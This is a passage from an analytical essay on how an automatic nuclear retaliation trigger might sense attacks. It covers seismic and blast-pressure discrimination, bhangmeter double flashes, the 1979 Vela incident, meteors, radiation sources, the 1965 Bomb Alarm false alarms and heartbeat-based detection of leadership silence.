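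A system whose seismic threshold was set from the underground formula would therefore miss many air bursts. An attack on a buried command post would probably use explosions at or near the surface, which shake the ground much more, but an attack on a city or on radio masts might use air bursts instead. Seismometers within a few kilometres would register an air burst because the blast wave presses down on the ground around them, but the explosion might destroy sensors that close.

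### Telling explosions from earthquakes

The simplest seismic detector compares the average signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a threshold. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that this method is robust because it does not depend on the signal's internal properties, and that this is also its weakness. Any sudden shaking can trigger the detector, so seismologists look at depth and the relative strength of different waves to identify the cause.

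A seismic event tens of kilometres underground cannot be a nuclear explosion, because nobody can place a bomb that deep. A shallow event could still be an earthquake, since many earthquakes are shallow, and shallow depths are hard to measure. The international bulletin that Kitov used gives a depth of 0 kilometres for a small earthquake in western China on 22 June 2020. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a US Geological Survey depth of 10 kilometres for what appears to be the same event.

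Seismologists also distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing body-wave magnitude with surface-wave magnitude. An explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the world for nuclear tests. According to its *Waveform data processing and analysis*, body-wave magnitude relies on measurements from more than 2,000 kilometres away. Surface waves take about ten minutes to travel 2,000 kilometres, so a trigger using this test would have to wait at least that long.

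The ratio of P waves to S waves is quicker to obtain. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and generates mainly P waves, whereas an earthquake slides one block of rock past another and generates strong S waves. A station 100 kilometres away receives both within about half a minute. However, wave sizes vary more at such distances than at much longer ones. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017), on North Korea's tests, attributes this to the uneven structure of the crust and upper mantle. Analysts therefore compare the ratio at particular frequencies with those from earlier explosions and earthquakes in the same area.

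CTBTO's software applies such tests automatically to every event in its reviewed bulletin, which has listed 34,000 to 39,000 events in most years since 2009. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, give the usual results:

| Result | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or otherwise non-nuclear | 32% |
| Not considered, because the magnitude is below 3.5 | 35% |
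| Too little data | 19% |
| Tested but not screened out | 14% |

The last two groups amount to roughly 12,000 events a year. The software keeps any doubtful event to avoid discarding a real test, so an event can fall into these groups without looking like a nuclear explosion. The software calculates a score for the ratio of P to S waves but does not use it, because experts from the member states found that using it would raise the risk of screening out an explosion. The software screens out about 45 percent of events just above magnitude 3.5 and about 95 percent of those above magnitude 6.

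A retaliation trigger could not use this procedure unchanged. Earthquakes would regularly satisfy the explosion condition if the trigger counted every doubtful event as an explosion, but counting all such events as natural would risk missing an attack.

None of these tests can identify an explosion as nuclear, because they measure how the source moved the rock, and a chemical explosion moves it in much the same way. Alimov studied a chemical explosion in Tashkent on 27 September 2023 in *Seismic diagnostics and analysis of the consequences of a chemical explosion* and found the high ratio of P to S waves that marks an explosion. Test-ban analysts need radioactive particles or gases from an explosion to show that it was nuclear.

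### The Kara Sea event of 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia was conducting weapons-related experiments at the site in mid-August, according to CIA (1997), so American officials had a reason to suspect a secret test. The event lay under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and a prototype of the international data centre located it automatically about an hour after it happened. Even so, State and Defense Department spokesmen said at the end of August that the event had "explosive characteristics", and in late September other officials still called it unresolved.

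Richards and Kim thought the evidence for an earthquake was straightforward. The water there is about 400 metres deep, and nobody had seen the large drilling operation that a test would require. The nearest station in the monitoring network, in northern Norway, was out of operation that day, so seismologists used a station in Finland outside the network, which had also recorded a Soviet nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya in 1990. The gap between the P and S waves was about eight seconds longer in 1997 than in 1990, which put the source about 80 kilometres farther from the station. The P waves were also weak relative to the S waves, and an aftershock followed four hours later. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* also grouped the event with earthquakes, using wave ratios at frequencies above 4 hertz.

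On 4 November the CIA announced that an expert panel had found the event "was not nuclear", though the panel could not say with certainty whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, even though the event was 130 kilometres from the test site (Arms Control Today, *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion*, 1997).

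This event was very small, and a large warhead exploding on the ground would produce a much clearer signal. But the reasons for the delay would also apply to an armed retaliation system. Officials already expected hostile activity, the best-placed sensor was not working, and the decisive comparison came from a station outside the official network, which is help that an officer in a sealed bunker would not have.

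A similar dispute arose in February 2026. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 was anything but an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. CTBTO (2026) reported two very small events 12 seconds apart and said its data alone could not establish their cause.

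Kitov reprocessed three days of recordings from the region by searching for signals that resembled those of earlier events. The search found 30 events, most at hours that suggested mining or other industrial work. This method can detect much weaker signals than the standard one, but it needs a recording of an earlier event within a few kilometres of the new one for nearby stations, or within tens of kilometres for distant stations. No such recording exists for a nuclear explosion in Moscow.

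### How blast pressure changes with yield and distance

An explosion in the air drives a shock front outward. As the front passes a pressure gauge, the pressure jumps almost instantly to a peak, falls back to normal and then briefly drops below it. The peak above normal atmospheric pressure is called the overpressure, and the time the pressure takes to return to normal is the positive phase.

Both depend on the cube root of the yield. If an explosion of yield W₁ produces a certain overpressure at distance R₁, an explosion of yield W₂ produces the same overpressure at distance R₂, where:

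**R₂ / R₁ = (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3)**

The energy of a blast spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of distance. A one-megaton explosion releases 1,000 times as much energy as a one-kiloton explosion, and at ten times the distance its blast has filled 1,000 times the volume, so the energy in each cubic metre is the same. The peak pressure 10 kilometres from the larger explosion is therefore about the same as it is 1 kilometre from the smaller one. But the larger blast wave is ten times as thick and moves at about the same speed, so it takes ten times as long to pass.

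The same arithmetic works for small charges. Every explosion in this table produces an overpressure of roughly a tenth of normal atmospheric pressure:

| Yield | Distance | Approximate length of positive phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 10 metres | 0.004 seconds |
| 1 tonne | 100 metres | 0.04 seconds |
| 1 kiloton | 1 kilometre | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 megaton | 10 kilometres | 4 seconds |

A gauge that recorded only the peak pressure could not distinguish a megaton warhead from a kilogram of explosive a saboteur had left nearby. A useful gauge must therefore record the whole rise and fall of the pressure, sampling often enough to capture a spike of a few milliseconds and running long enough to cover several seconds. The peak then gives the ratio of distance to the cube root of yield, and the length of the positive phase, when the pressure is above normal, gives the cube root itself. A computer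 can estimate both yield and distance from these two numbers.

The estimate of yield is rough because it depends on the cube of the duration. If the computer overestimates the duration by 25 percent, it overestimates the yield by about 95 percent, since 1.25³ is about 1.95. Hills and buildings can also reflect the wave and distort its shape. Because only about half of a nuclear weapon's energy goes into blast, a two-kiloton nuclear explosion produces nearly the same pressure wave as a one-kiloton chemical explosion.

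Even so, duration is a useful safeguard. At the overpressure in the table, a positive phase of one second implies a yield of about 16 kilotons, far more than any likely chemical accident. A 100-kiloton warhead would produce a positive phase of nearly two seconds. A designer could therefore exclude depot explosions by requiring a long pulse. The positive phase is shorter close to an explosion, so the required length would have to vary with the peak overpressure. The rule would miss small nuclear weapons, and it would not exclude a 20-kiloton terrorist bomb or a large meteor.

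The air pressure signal travels more slowly than ground shock. A blast wave takes nearly half a minute to travel 10 kilometres, while the P wave takes about two seconds. Farther away, the blast weakens into infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear. Infrasound takes almost an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, so a trigger that had to act within minutes could use air pressure only from gauges fairly close to the explosion.

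### Chemical explosions that resemble small nuclear ones

The largest chemical explosions overlap in yield with the smallest nuclear ones. On 4 August 2020, a store of ammonium nitrate blew up in the port of Beirut. Most estimates put the yield between 500 and 1,000 tonnes of TNT. On 18 September 2024, Ukrainian drones struck an ammunition depot near Toropets in western Russia. The Romanian earthquake institute, whose stations in Romania detected the explosion, reported that the depot held about 30,000 tonnes of munitions (NIEP, 2024). Estimates of the explosion's yield range from 200 to 1,800 tonnes of TNT.

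An older accident, at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse in 2001, shows how poorly magnitude indicates the yield of an explosion on the surface. The last column gives the magnitude that the Semipalatinsk formula would predict if each explosion had been deep in hard rock:

| Explosion | Estimated yield | Recorded magnitude | Magnitude from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse, 2001 | 20 to 40 tonnes | 3.4 | 3.2 to 3.4 |
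| Beirut, 2020 | 500 to 1,000 tonnes | 3.3 | 4.2 to 4.5 |
| Toropets, 2024 | 200 to 1,800 tonnes | 2.5 to 2.8 | 3.9 to 4.6 |

The smallest explosion had the highest magnitude. The comparison is approximate, because agencies use different magnitude scales and the formula is less reliable below a kiloton. But the gaps for Beirut and Toropets are about as expected when much of the energy escapes into the air. Munitions at a depot may also explode in stages, so no single shock reflects the total yield.

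Another Russian arsenal blew up on 22 April 2025, near Kirzhach, northeast of Moscow. According to the Payne Institute's *Satellite Data Shows Massive Fire Following Russian Arsenal Explosion* (2025), Russia's defence ministry blamed a breach of safety rules. The first blast set off detonations that continued into the next day.

Neither Russian explosion would have produced much pressure or shaking in Moscow. A depot fire would be more dangerous beside a sensor station, such as one on a military base that stores its own munitions. If each new detonation restarted the waiting period in Yarynich's rule, a depot that burned all night could prolong that period for many hours in an armed system, and a communications failure at any point during that time would pass authority to the bunker. The fire could also satisfy a rule that required several explosions, unless the system checked that they had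 happened in different places.

### Why test-ban analysts have more time

The international network that monitors for nuclear tests is the nearest public equivalent to a trigger's sensors. At the end of 2025, 293 of its 321 planned stations had met all their technical requirements, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). These included 155 of 170 seismic stations and 54 of 60 infrasound stations. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (CTBTO, 2026).

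Some of the equipment is always out of order, even in peacetime. The communications links that carry data to Vienna were available 96.6 percent of the time in 2025, below the target of 99.5 percent. Long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations caused most of the shortfall. CTBTO also placed 18 urgent orders for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. If a retaliation system had equally reliable links, about one in thirty would be down at any moment before an attack began.

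Seismic detection takes from seconds to tens of minutes, depending partly on the size of the event, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. Most of the time after that goes into working out which signals belong together and what caused them. Computers produce a first list of events within an hour, a second within four hours and a third within six, as slower signals and data from additional stations arrive. Analysts then check every entry. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* gives two days for this review, although the current target is ten days because the treaty is not yet in force.

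During the review, analysts remove events that never happened, add ones that the software missed, and correct cases where it merged two events or split one into two. A split event would be a serious error in a trigger that counted explosions, because one bomb could register as two. The review cuts the number of events that qualify for further attention by about half. Kitov adds that only about 60 percent of the events in the final bulletin come from the last automatic list. Analysts find the rest in other ways, sometimes by searching the recordings from scratch.

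Test-ban analysts have time for this work because they study a test after it has happened, and a later finding is still useful. A retaliation system has to act before further warheads destroy the bunker, its communications or the surviving missiles. Barrett notes that Russia and the United States can each launch hundreds of missiles within minutes of a perceived attack. Yarynich's rule includes no delay for checking the readings.

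The trigger's task is also easier in one respect, because it has to recognise very large explosions near its own sensors rather than a hidden 500-tonne test on another continent. For such explosions, a long pressure pulse and a high ratio of P to S waves could provide good evidence in under a minute. A single small weapon, an air burst far from any gauge, or an attack that destroys the nearest stations before they can report is harder to detect.

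Better software may narrow the gap between the automatic lists and the reviewed bulletin. In 2025, experts from CTBTO's member states approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA, which uses probabilities to decide which signals came from the same event. Analysts will still review the results, but they will start from NET-VISA's list.

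## Flash and radiation as signs of a nuclear explosion

Light and radiation are much stronger evidence of a nuclear explosion than ground shock and air pressure, which cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. The fireball of a nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere flashes twice, and the nuclear reaction gives off gamma rays and neutrons. Light and gamma rays also reach a sensor well before the blast that may destroy it.

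### Why the fireball flashes twice

*Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch, 1979), written for Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, describes how the flash forms. Within a microsecond, the explosion heats the bomb's material to about 10 million degrees. X-rays from this material heat the first few metres of surrounding air to about a million degrees, creating a fireball that drives a shock front outward. The front is a thin shell of compressed air that glows brightly but is opaque, so it hides the hotter gas inside.

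The shell gives off more light as its surface grows, but it also cools as it sweeps up cold air. The cooling soon outweighs the growth and ends the first flash. The cooling shell then becomes transparent, so light from the hot interior escapes and the fireball brightens again until the interior cools too.

In a 19-kiloton test in Nevada on 1 May 1952, the fireball's light first peaked about 0.3 milliseconds after detonation, dimmed to a minimum at 12 milliseconds and peaked again at about 130 milliseconds. The fireball was 200 metres across at the minimum and 355 metres across just before the second peak. The two peaks were about equally bright, but the second lasted 100 times longer and accounted for about 99 percent of the light.

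Bomb design hardly affects this pattern, because the fireball soon contains far more air than bomb. Yield does affect the timing. An optical detector called a bhangmeter records brightness against time, and the time to the minimum gives an estimate of the yield. The time grows roughly with the square root of the yield, so scaling from the Nevada test gives:

**Y ≈ 19 × (t / 12)²**

Y is the yield in kilotons and t is the time to the minimum in milliseconds.

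| Yield | Time to minimum | Time to second peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 milliseconds | 35 milliseconds |
| 19 kilotons | 12 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds |
| 100 kilotons | 28 milliseconds | 270 milliseconds |
| 1 megaton | 87 milliseconds | 740 milliseconds |

A sensor in view of the fireball could therefore identify the explosion of even a large warhead in about a second, faster than any test based on ground shock or air pressure. But the double flash appears only below an altitude of about 30 kilometres. A trigger that required it would miss a burst high above the country, and thick cloud or a hill could hide a lower one.

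### Lightning and the problem of distance

Barasch called the signature "unmistakable" because nothing else on Earth matches both its power and its duration. A one-kiloton explosion radiates about a trillion joules in half a second. At its peak, it gives off more than ten times the power that all American power stations could generate in 1979. The rare lightning strokes known as superbolts emit about a billion joules of visible light in a single short pulse. Barasch considered an ordinary stroke followed by an unusually long superbolt, which would roughly imitate the two peaks, but this would still be about 400 times too weak, and nobody had observed a superbolt that lasted long enough.

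This argument assumes that the detector can measure its distance from the light. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a source 400 times weaker looks equally bright from a twentieth of the distance. Barasch's hypothetical lightning 500 metres from a ground sensor would look as bright as a one-kiloton explosion 10 kilometres away. To distinguish them, the sensor would have to rely on timing alone or compare its reading with those of other sensors some distance away.

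A satellite seems to avoid the problem for flashes on Earth, which are all roughly the same distance below it. The problem remains when light comes from something very close to the satellite, and American scientists have argued since 1980 about whether this happened in 1979.

### The double flash of 22 September 1979

At 00:53 UTC that day, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash from somewhere in a region covering parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, southern Africa and Antarctica. The light reached its minimum after 5 milliseconds and its second peak after 53. By the formula above, the minimum implies a yield of about 3 kilotons, and the second peak gives a similar figure.

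The Vela satellites carried bhangmeters to detect secret nuclear tests. Lightning, cosmic particles and direct sunlight had triggered these sensors hundreds of thousands of times, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). The satellites had recorded only 41 double flashes, 12 of them by Vela 6911, and later data had confirmed every one as a nuclear explosion. That record is impressive, but it comes from years when real double flashes were common because several countries were openly testing weapons in the atmosphere.

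Officials at first suspected a test by South Africa, Israel or both. The White House then asked eight scientists, chaired by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine the evidence. In January 1980 the panel could not decide whether the flash was nuclear, according to *South Atlantic Event*, a memorandum by the president's science adviser (Press, 1980). The lack of corroboration mattered greatly because other evidence had been found for every earlier nuclear signal. By May the panel had concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear.

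The panel's main reason for doubting that the signal came from a nuclear explosion was a mismatch between the satellite's two bhangmeters. One was more sensitive, so their readings should have differed by a predictable amount throughout, but they did so only during the first pulse. A distant explosion should look the same to two sensors 30 centimetres apart, whereas an object a few metres away might not. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors. It grouped the signal with the "zoo", roughly a hundred unexplained signals from the Vela satellites.

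Wright and De Geer gave the most detailed reply in 2017, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. They found a similar mismatch in Vela's recording of a 1974 French nuclear test, beginning after about 100 milliseconds. They attributed the mismatch to changes in the background signal, which could have begun earlier on an old satellite. The panel had found the 1979 signal unlike that of any of 12 confirmed explosions, but it had cut off those 12 recordings where the background began to change.

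A memory fault also made Vela 6911 lose the second half of every recording from July 1972 to March 1978, the half where the disputed mismatch appeared in the 1979 recording. Only one confirmed explosion followed before the 1979 flash, and it was too weak to trigger the less sensitive detector. So nobody had a recent, complete recording of a real explosion from both sensors to compare with the flash. But laser checks showed that the sensors were working normally, which counts somewhat against ageing equipment as the explanation.

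Wright and De Geer also doubt that debris could have entered the sensors' view in the right way. Solar panels covered 24 of the satellite's 26 sides, and only the six next to the sensors were well placed to send debris into view. In a high-speed impact on brittle material, most debris flies off at right angles to the surface, which in this case is away from the sensors' view. The panel that proposed this scenario never published a working model of it.

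One of Wright and De Geer's statistical arguments is much weaker than it looks. In a sample of 83 zoo events, 39 were below a brightness limit set just above that of the 1979 flash, and three lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If the two properties are independent, the chance that an event has both is 39/83 × 3/83, or about 0.017. Wright and De Geer say that such an event would occur once in 5,000, but 0.017 is already the chance for each event, so the correct figure is about one in 59, and the sample should contain one or two. The case for a nuclear explosion has to depend on the features that the zoo events lacked, above all a first pulse that had the shape of a real explosion's first pulse in both sensors.

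The search for other evidence produced hints but no proof. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) argued that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of some Australian sheep was consistent with fallout from a test. They also cited underwater sounds that the Naval Research Laboratory had analysed in a 300-page report that remained classified. According to a Space.com article, *The Vela Incident*, a 2022 study found signs of a shock wave in satellite data on the ozone layer taken about 17 minutes after the flash.

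Coincidences are hard to weigh in a search this wide. A radio telescope in Puerto Rico had detected a disturbance moving through the upper atmosphere, and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts put the chance of such a coincidence at no more than 0.02. But anyone searching 50 unrelated records should expect to find about one coincidence that unlikely. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) accused an agency representative of the related mistake of counting any random data as support for an explosion.

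The experts never agreed on whether the 1979 event was a nuclear explosion. Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, first bet two to one that it was, but changed his mind as the panel worked. According to a State Department memorandum, *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979* (Martin, 1980), Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency called the panel's report a politically motivated whitewash. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* describes a discussion in Washington forty years later among several of those involved. Richard Muller, another member of the panel, put the likelihood of a nuclear event "as close to zero as it gets", and De Geer and Wright sharply disagreed with him. Nobody answered when a former official asked whether anyone had knowledge that could settle the matter.

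On balance, published analysis now favours a nuclear test, mainly because the meteoroid explanation depends on so many coincidences. Doubt remains because only one satellite detected the flash, no search found clear radioactive debris from it, and governments still withhold some of the best evidence. Those who trust the shape of the signal attribute it to a nuclear explosion that was imperfectly recorded, while those who expected corroboration, which had always turned up before, think an odd signal happened to resemble one from an explosion.

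The people who ran the satellites could accept a doubtful alarm. Press (1980), in the June memorandum *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, noted that if the system had failed, it had "failed safe" by giving a false alarm instead of missing an explosion. He advised intelligence agencies to keep their detection thresholds low enough to produce occasional false alarms. This is sensible when an alarm leads to an investigation, but in an armed retaliation system, a false alarm would wrongly satisfy the explosion condition.

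### Meteors

A large meteor can produce a brilliant flash and a pressure wave. It enters the atmosphere at more than 11 kilometres a second, and the air in front of it heats and slows it until it breaks up. Much of its kinetic energy then turns into heat, light and blast within a few seconds.

In October 1990 an asteroid exploded over the central Pacific, releasing more than one kiloton of energy. American satellites first registered it as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took several months to identify it, according to Barrett. He lists a meteor strike near Moscow among the events that could set off Perimeter's sensors.

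The best-observed case occurred on the morning of 15 February 2013, when an object about 20 metres across exploded some 30 kilometres up near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, with an energy of roughly 400 to 500 kilotons. The explosion briefly outshone the sun. The blast wave reached the city more than two minutes later, broke windows in thousands of buildings and injured about 1,500 people, many of whom had gone to the window to look at the trail. Seismometers recorded weak shaking, and infrasound stations detected the wave thousands of kilometres away.

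A simple light sensor and pressure gauge in Chelyabinsk would both have reported an explosion. A bhangmeter should not have, because the meteor brightened and faded over several seconds, whereas a nuclear explosion of that size would have reached its first peak in a few milliseconds or less. Another clue was the two-minute delay before the blast, which puts the source roughly 40 kilometres away, since sound travels about a kilometre in three seconds. If sensors at several places measure that delay, a computer can work out the height as well. The meteor also gave off no burst of gamma rays or neutrons.

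An explosion at high altitude does not prove that the source was a meteor, since a warhead can explode at any altitude. A larger or tougher object from space could also explode much closer to the ground. In 1908 one exploded several kilometres above the Tunguska region of Siberia with an energy of several megatons or more, flattening about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Readings from nearby pressure gauges and seismometers could easily have been mistaken for those of a large warhead.

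Barrett put the worldwide rate at about eight explosions a year of at least one kiloton and one a year of at least 20 kilotons, using estimates from 1994. Later satellite records indicate lower rates. In 2002 the Canadian astronomer Peter Brown and his colleagues fitted a curve to about 300 explosions that American satellites had recorded over eight and a half years:

**N = 3.7 × E^(−0.9)**

N is the number of meteor explosions worldwide each year with an energy of at least E kilotons. If meteors fall evenly over the globe, about 3.4 percent of these explosions happen over Russia and about 0.006 percent within 100 kilometres of Moscow.

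| Energy at least | Worldwide | Over Russia | Within 100 km of Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4 a year | once in 8 years | once in 4,000 years |
| 20 kilotons | once in 4 years | once in 120 years | once in 65,000 years |
| 100 kilotons | once in 17 years | once in 500 years | once in 280,000 years |
| 500 kilotons | once in 70 years | once in 2,000 years | once in a million years |

The rates in the last two rows of the table are probably too low. The Tunguska and Chelyabinsk explosions both happened over Russia within 105 years, which would be very unlikely at those rates. After Chelyabinsk, Brown and his colleagues argued that objects tens of metres across may strike up to ten times as often as previously estimated. Another large meteor exploded over the Bering Sea near Kamchatka in December 2018, and NASA first estimated its energy at 173 kilotons.

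Even with a tenfold increase, a meteor would hardly ever look like a nuclear attack on Moscow. But a trigger with sensors all over Russia would have to rule out a meteor that exploded with a kiloton or more of energy about once a decade, though the trigger would be armed for only a small part of that time.

### Sunlight

Sunlight caused many of the Vela triggers, but its effect depends on where a sensor points. Sunlight can reach a satellite's Earth-facing sensor directly or by reflecting off clouds, water or another object in space. Reflected sunlight also caused the Soviet missile alarm of 1983. A ground sensor near a target is easier to protect from false triggers, because steady sunlight changes far too slowly to resemble a nuclear flash. A moving shadow or a swinging reflective surface could still produce a brief pulse, which is another reason to check the timing of both peaks.

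### Prompt radiation and fallout

A nuclear explosion produces two forms of radiation that need different detectors. The first is a prompt burst, mainly of gamma rays and neutrons from the nuclear reaction and the early fireball. It begins within a microsecond and is mostly over within a minute. The second comes from fallout, the radioactive material left by the explosion that settles to the ground or drifts away on the wind.

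The prompt burst of radiation is very strong evidence of a nuclear reaction, but it does not travel far. Each extra kilometre of air cuts the dose by a factor of ten or more, and earth or concrete stops most of it. The sensor therefore has to be above ground within a few kilometres of the explosion, and it has to send its report before the blast arrives. Protecting a whole country would take a very large number of sensors, so the method suits a few known targets.

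Fallout spreads much farther but arrives later. A burst at ground level sucks up soil and drops radioactive dust downwind within minutes to hours. If the fireball never touches the ground, the burst produces little local fallout. Korobushin, the Soviet general who described an automatic trigger, mentioned radioactivity as one of the signs it used but did not specify which kind. If the sensors measured fallout and the rule required it, an air burst over Moscow could destroy the leadership without satisfying the explosion condition.

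Natural sources of prompt radiation are weak. In 2017 a Japanese team led by the physicist Teruaki Enoto detected gamma rays and signs of neutrons from a lightning stroke on the coast of the Sea of Japan. A detector set to respond to very small bursts might therefore react to a storm, but one with a threshold set for a nearby nuclear explosion would not. An accidental chain reaction in a nuclear plant also emits gamma rays and neutrons, but only detectors on or near the site would register them.

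The radiation from reactor accidents mostly resembles fallout. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, radiation levels rose steeply in the surrounding area, and wind carried radioactive material across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away detected it two days later. At Fukushima in March 2011, hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings while radioactive material was escaping, so a nearby pressure gauge and radiation meter could both have responded. Neither accident sent a burst of gamma rays and neutrons far beyond the plant.

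In late September and early October 2017, air filters across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, most likely from a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. Russia denied that its plant was responsible. The amounts were far too small to register on an ordinary radiation meter in the countries that detected them. Laboratories could easily rule out a nuclear explosion, because an explosion produces dozens of radioactive substances and the filters held almost nothing but ruthenium.

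The 2019 accident near Arkhangelsk, which seismometers recorded, is more troublesome. It happened at the Nyonoksa missile range during what American officials described as an attempt to recover a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In Severodvinsk, about 30 kilometres away, gamma radiation briefly rose to up to 16 times its normal level. Russia's weather service then found short-lived isotopes of barium, strontium and lanthanum, which form when uranium or plutonium atoms split. A trigger that combined a shock with a rise in radiation would have registered the accident as a small nuclear explosion.

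| Event | Prompt gamma and neutron detector | Radiation meter | Air filter and laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Strong signal within a few kilometres | Rises where fallout comes down | Many fresh fission products |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | No signal away from the plant | Large, lasting rise over a wide area | Many fission products |
| Ruthenium release, 2017 | No signal | No noticeable rise across Europe | Ruthenium almost alone |
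| Nyonoksa, 2019 | No signal expected in Severodvinsk | Brief rise in Severodvinsk | A few short-lived fission products |

Laboratory analysis separates these cases best, but it takes hours or days, including the time it takes the air to reach the filter. A radiation meter is quick enough for a trigger but cannot distinguish a bomb's radiation from a reactor's. Only the prompt detector is both quick and specific, but it covers the smallest area.

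In the days after the Nyonoksa accident, several Russian stations that sample the air for the international test-ban network stopped sending data. The network's head said the operators had reported communication problems, while American officials suspected Russia was hiding something. Outsiders could not tell from the missing data whether the equipment had failed or somebody had switched it off.

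### The American Bomb Alarm System

The Bomb Alarm System, which the United States built in the early 1960s, had to deal with the same ambiguity. The telegraph company Western Union installed it for the Air Force, placing optical sensors around military bases, cities and other likely targets, usually three to a target. Each sensor was designed to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion and report over telephone and telegraph lines to display boards in command centres. The system was meant to show commanders that a bomb had exploded, and where, before the lines from that area went dead.

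The design relied on light travelling faster than the blast wave. A sensor 15 kilometres from an explosion would detect the flash at once and have more than half a minute to report it before the blast arrived. When there was no alarm, the sensor regularly signalled that it was working. The display showed green for normal operation, yellow for a fault or a lost connection and red for a nuclear explosion.

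On 9 November 1965, a badly set protective relay at a power station near Niagara Falls started a blackout that cut off about 30 million people across much of the north-eastern United States and part of Ontario. The displays for the affected sensors should all have turned yellow. Two of them, for different cities, turned red because of circuit errors, according to Alan Phillips, a Canadian physician who compiled a list of nuclear false alarms in the 1990s. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, though the military apparently did not. Phillips wrote some three decades later and did not explain the circuit errors, so his account is stronger evidence that the false reds occurred than of what caused them.

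The order of the signals contains more information than their final colour:

| Event | Signals on the display |
|---|---|
| The sensor or its line fails | Green, then yellow |
| A nuclear explosion some distance away | Green, then red, then yellow if the blast destroys the sensor |
| An explosion that destroys the sensor or its line before it can report | Green, then yellow |
| The false alarms of 1965 | Green, then red |

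Better circuits could have prevented the false reds. A sensor could send a coded message that includes the times and brightness of both peaks, which a failing power supply would be very unlikely to produce by accident. A battery would keep the sensor working through a power cut. The display could also show red only after a second sensor at the same target reported the same flash, although fog or a building might block that sensor's view of a real explosion.

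None of these improvements distinguishes a broken sensor from one that a bomb destroyed before it could report, because both go from green to yellow. In 1965 an official who saw yellow lights could telephone the area or turn on a radio, but a machine would need a rule for interpreting them. If it ignored yellow lights, an enemy could disable the sensors before attacking. If it counted them as a sign of an explosion, a regional power cut would register as a nuclear attack on every city that lost electricity.

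## Silence from the leadership as a sign that it is dead

The other half of a trigger condition treats silence from the leaders, or from a building where they should be, as a sign that they can no longer give orders. This silence is ambiguous, just as the yellow lights of the Bomb Alarm System could mean a fault or a bomb.

### What counts as silence

A designer who uses silence as an indicator has to specify which channels the system monitors, who is at the other end, what signal shows that they are alive, and how long every channel must stay quiet. Published accounts of Perimeter include few of these details. Thompson names the links to the General Staff's war room but does not mention a minimum period of silence or what a link must carry to count as working.

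The risk of mistaking silence for death depends heavily on whose communications the system monitors. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters cut the lines at Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday residence in Crimea, including the one that served his nuclear suitcase. He was out of reach for about three days, alive and unhurt, while the General Staff in Moscow went on working. A system that monitored the supreme commander would have registered his loss, even though one that monitored the General Staff would have detected nothing unusual.

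A system can monitor the tone or data stream that a working line always carries, and react when it stops. People at the command post can also send a message at set intervals, which engineers call a heartbeat, to show that they are alive, and the system can react when the messages stop. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the commander of a British missile submarine who has lost contact with London does something similar, checking, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

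Equipment that monitors the communication line can detect a break within seconds. A regular signal that a person must send takes longer to reveal a problem, but it is better evidence of whether people are still alive.

Suppose a command post sends a heartbeat, a message confirming that it still works, every five minutes, and one message in 100 gets lost. That makes about 105,000 messages a year. If the system reacts to two missing messages in a row, it will register a false silence about ten times a year. If it waits for three, false silences fall to about one in ten years, but the system needs 10 to 15 minutes to notice a real decapitation, instead of 5 to 10. The calculation assumes that messages go missing independently. A broken switch would lose them all in a row, so a third or fourth missing message would add almost no evidence that the leadership was dead.

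Both methods reverse the usual fail-safe principle of safety engineering, by which a lift brake grips when the power goes off. A system that moves towards launch when it loses a signal is "fail-deadly". Blair uses this term for the message with which the General Staff opened the 1984 exercise.

Silence from the leadership is good evidence that it is dead only if living leaders would almost certainly have been heard. Suppose a decapitating attack silences the monitored lines 95 percent of the time, and that in peacetime they are down 0.1 percent of the time. Silence is then 950 times as likely after such an attack as on an ordinary day. If a war or a storm keeps the lines down 20 percent of the time, the ratio falls to less than five, although the console looks the same.

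### The broken switch of 1961

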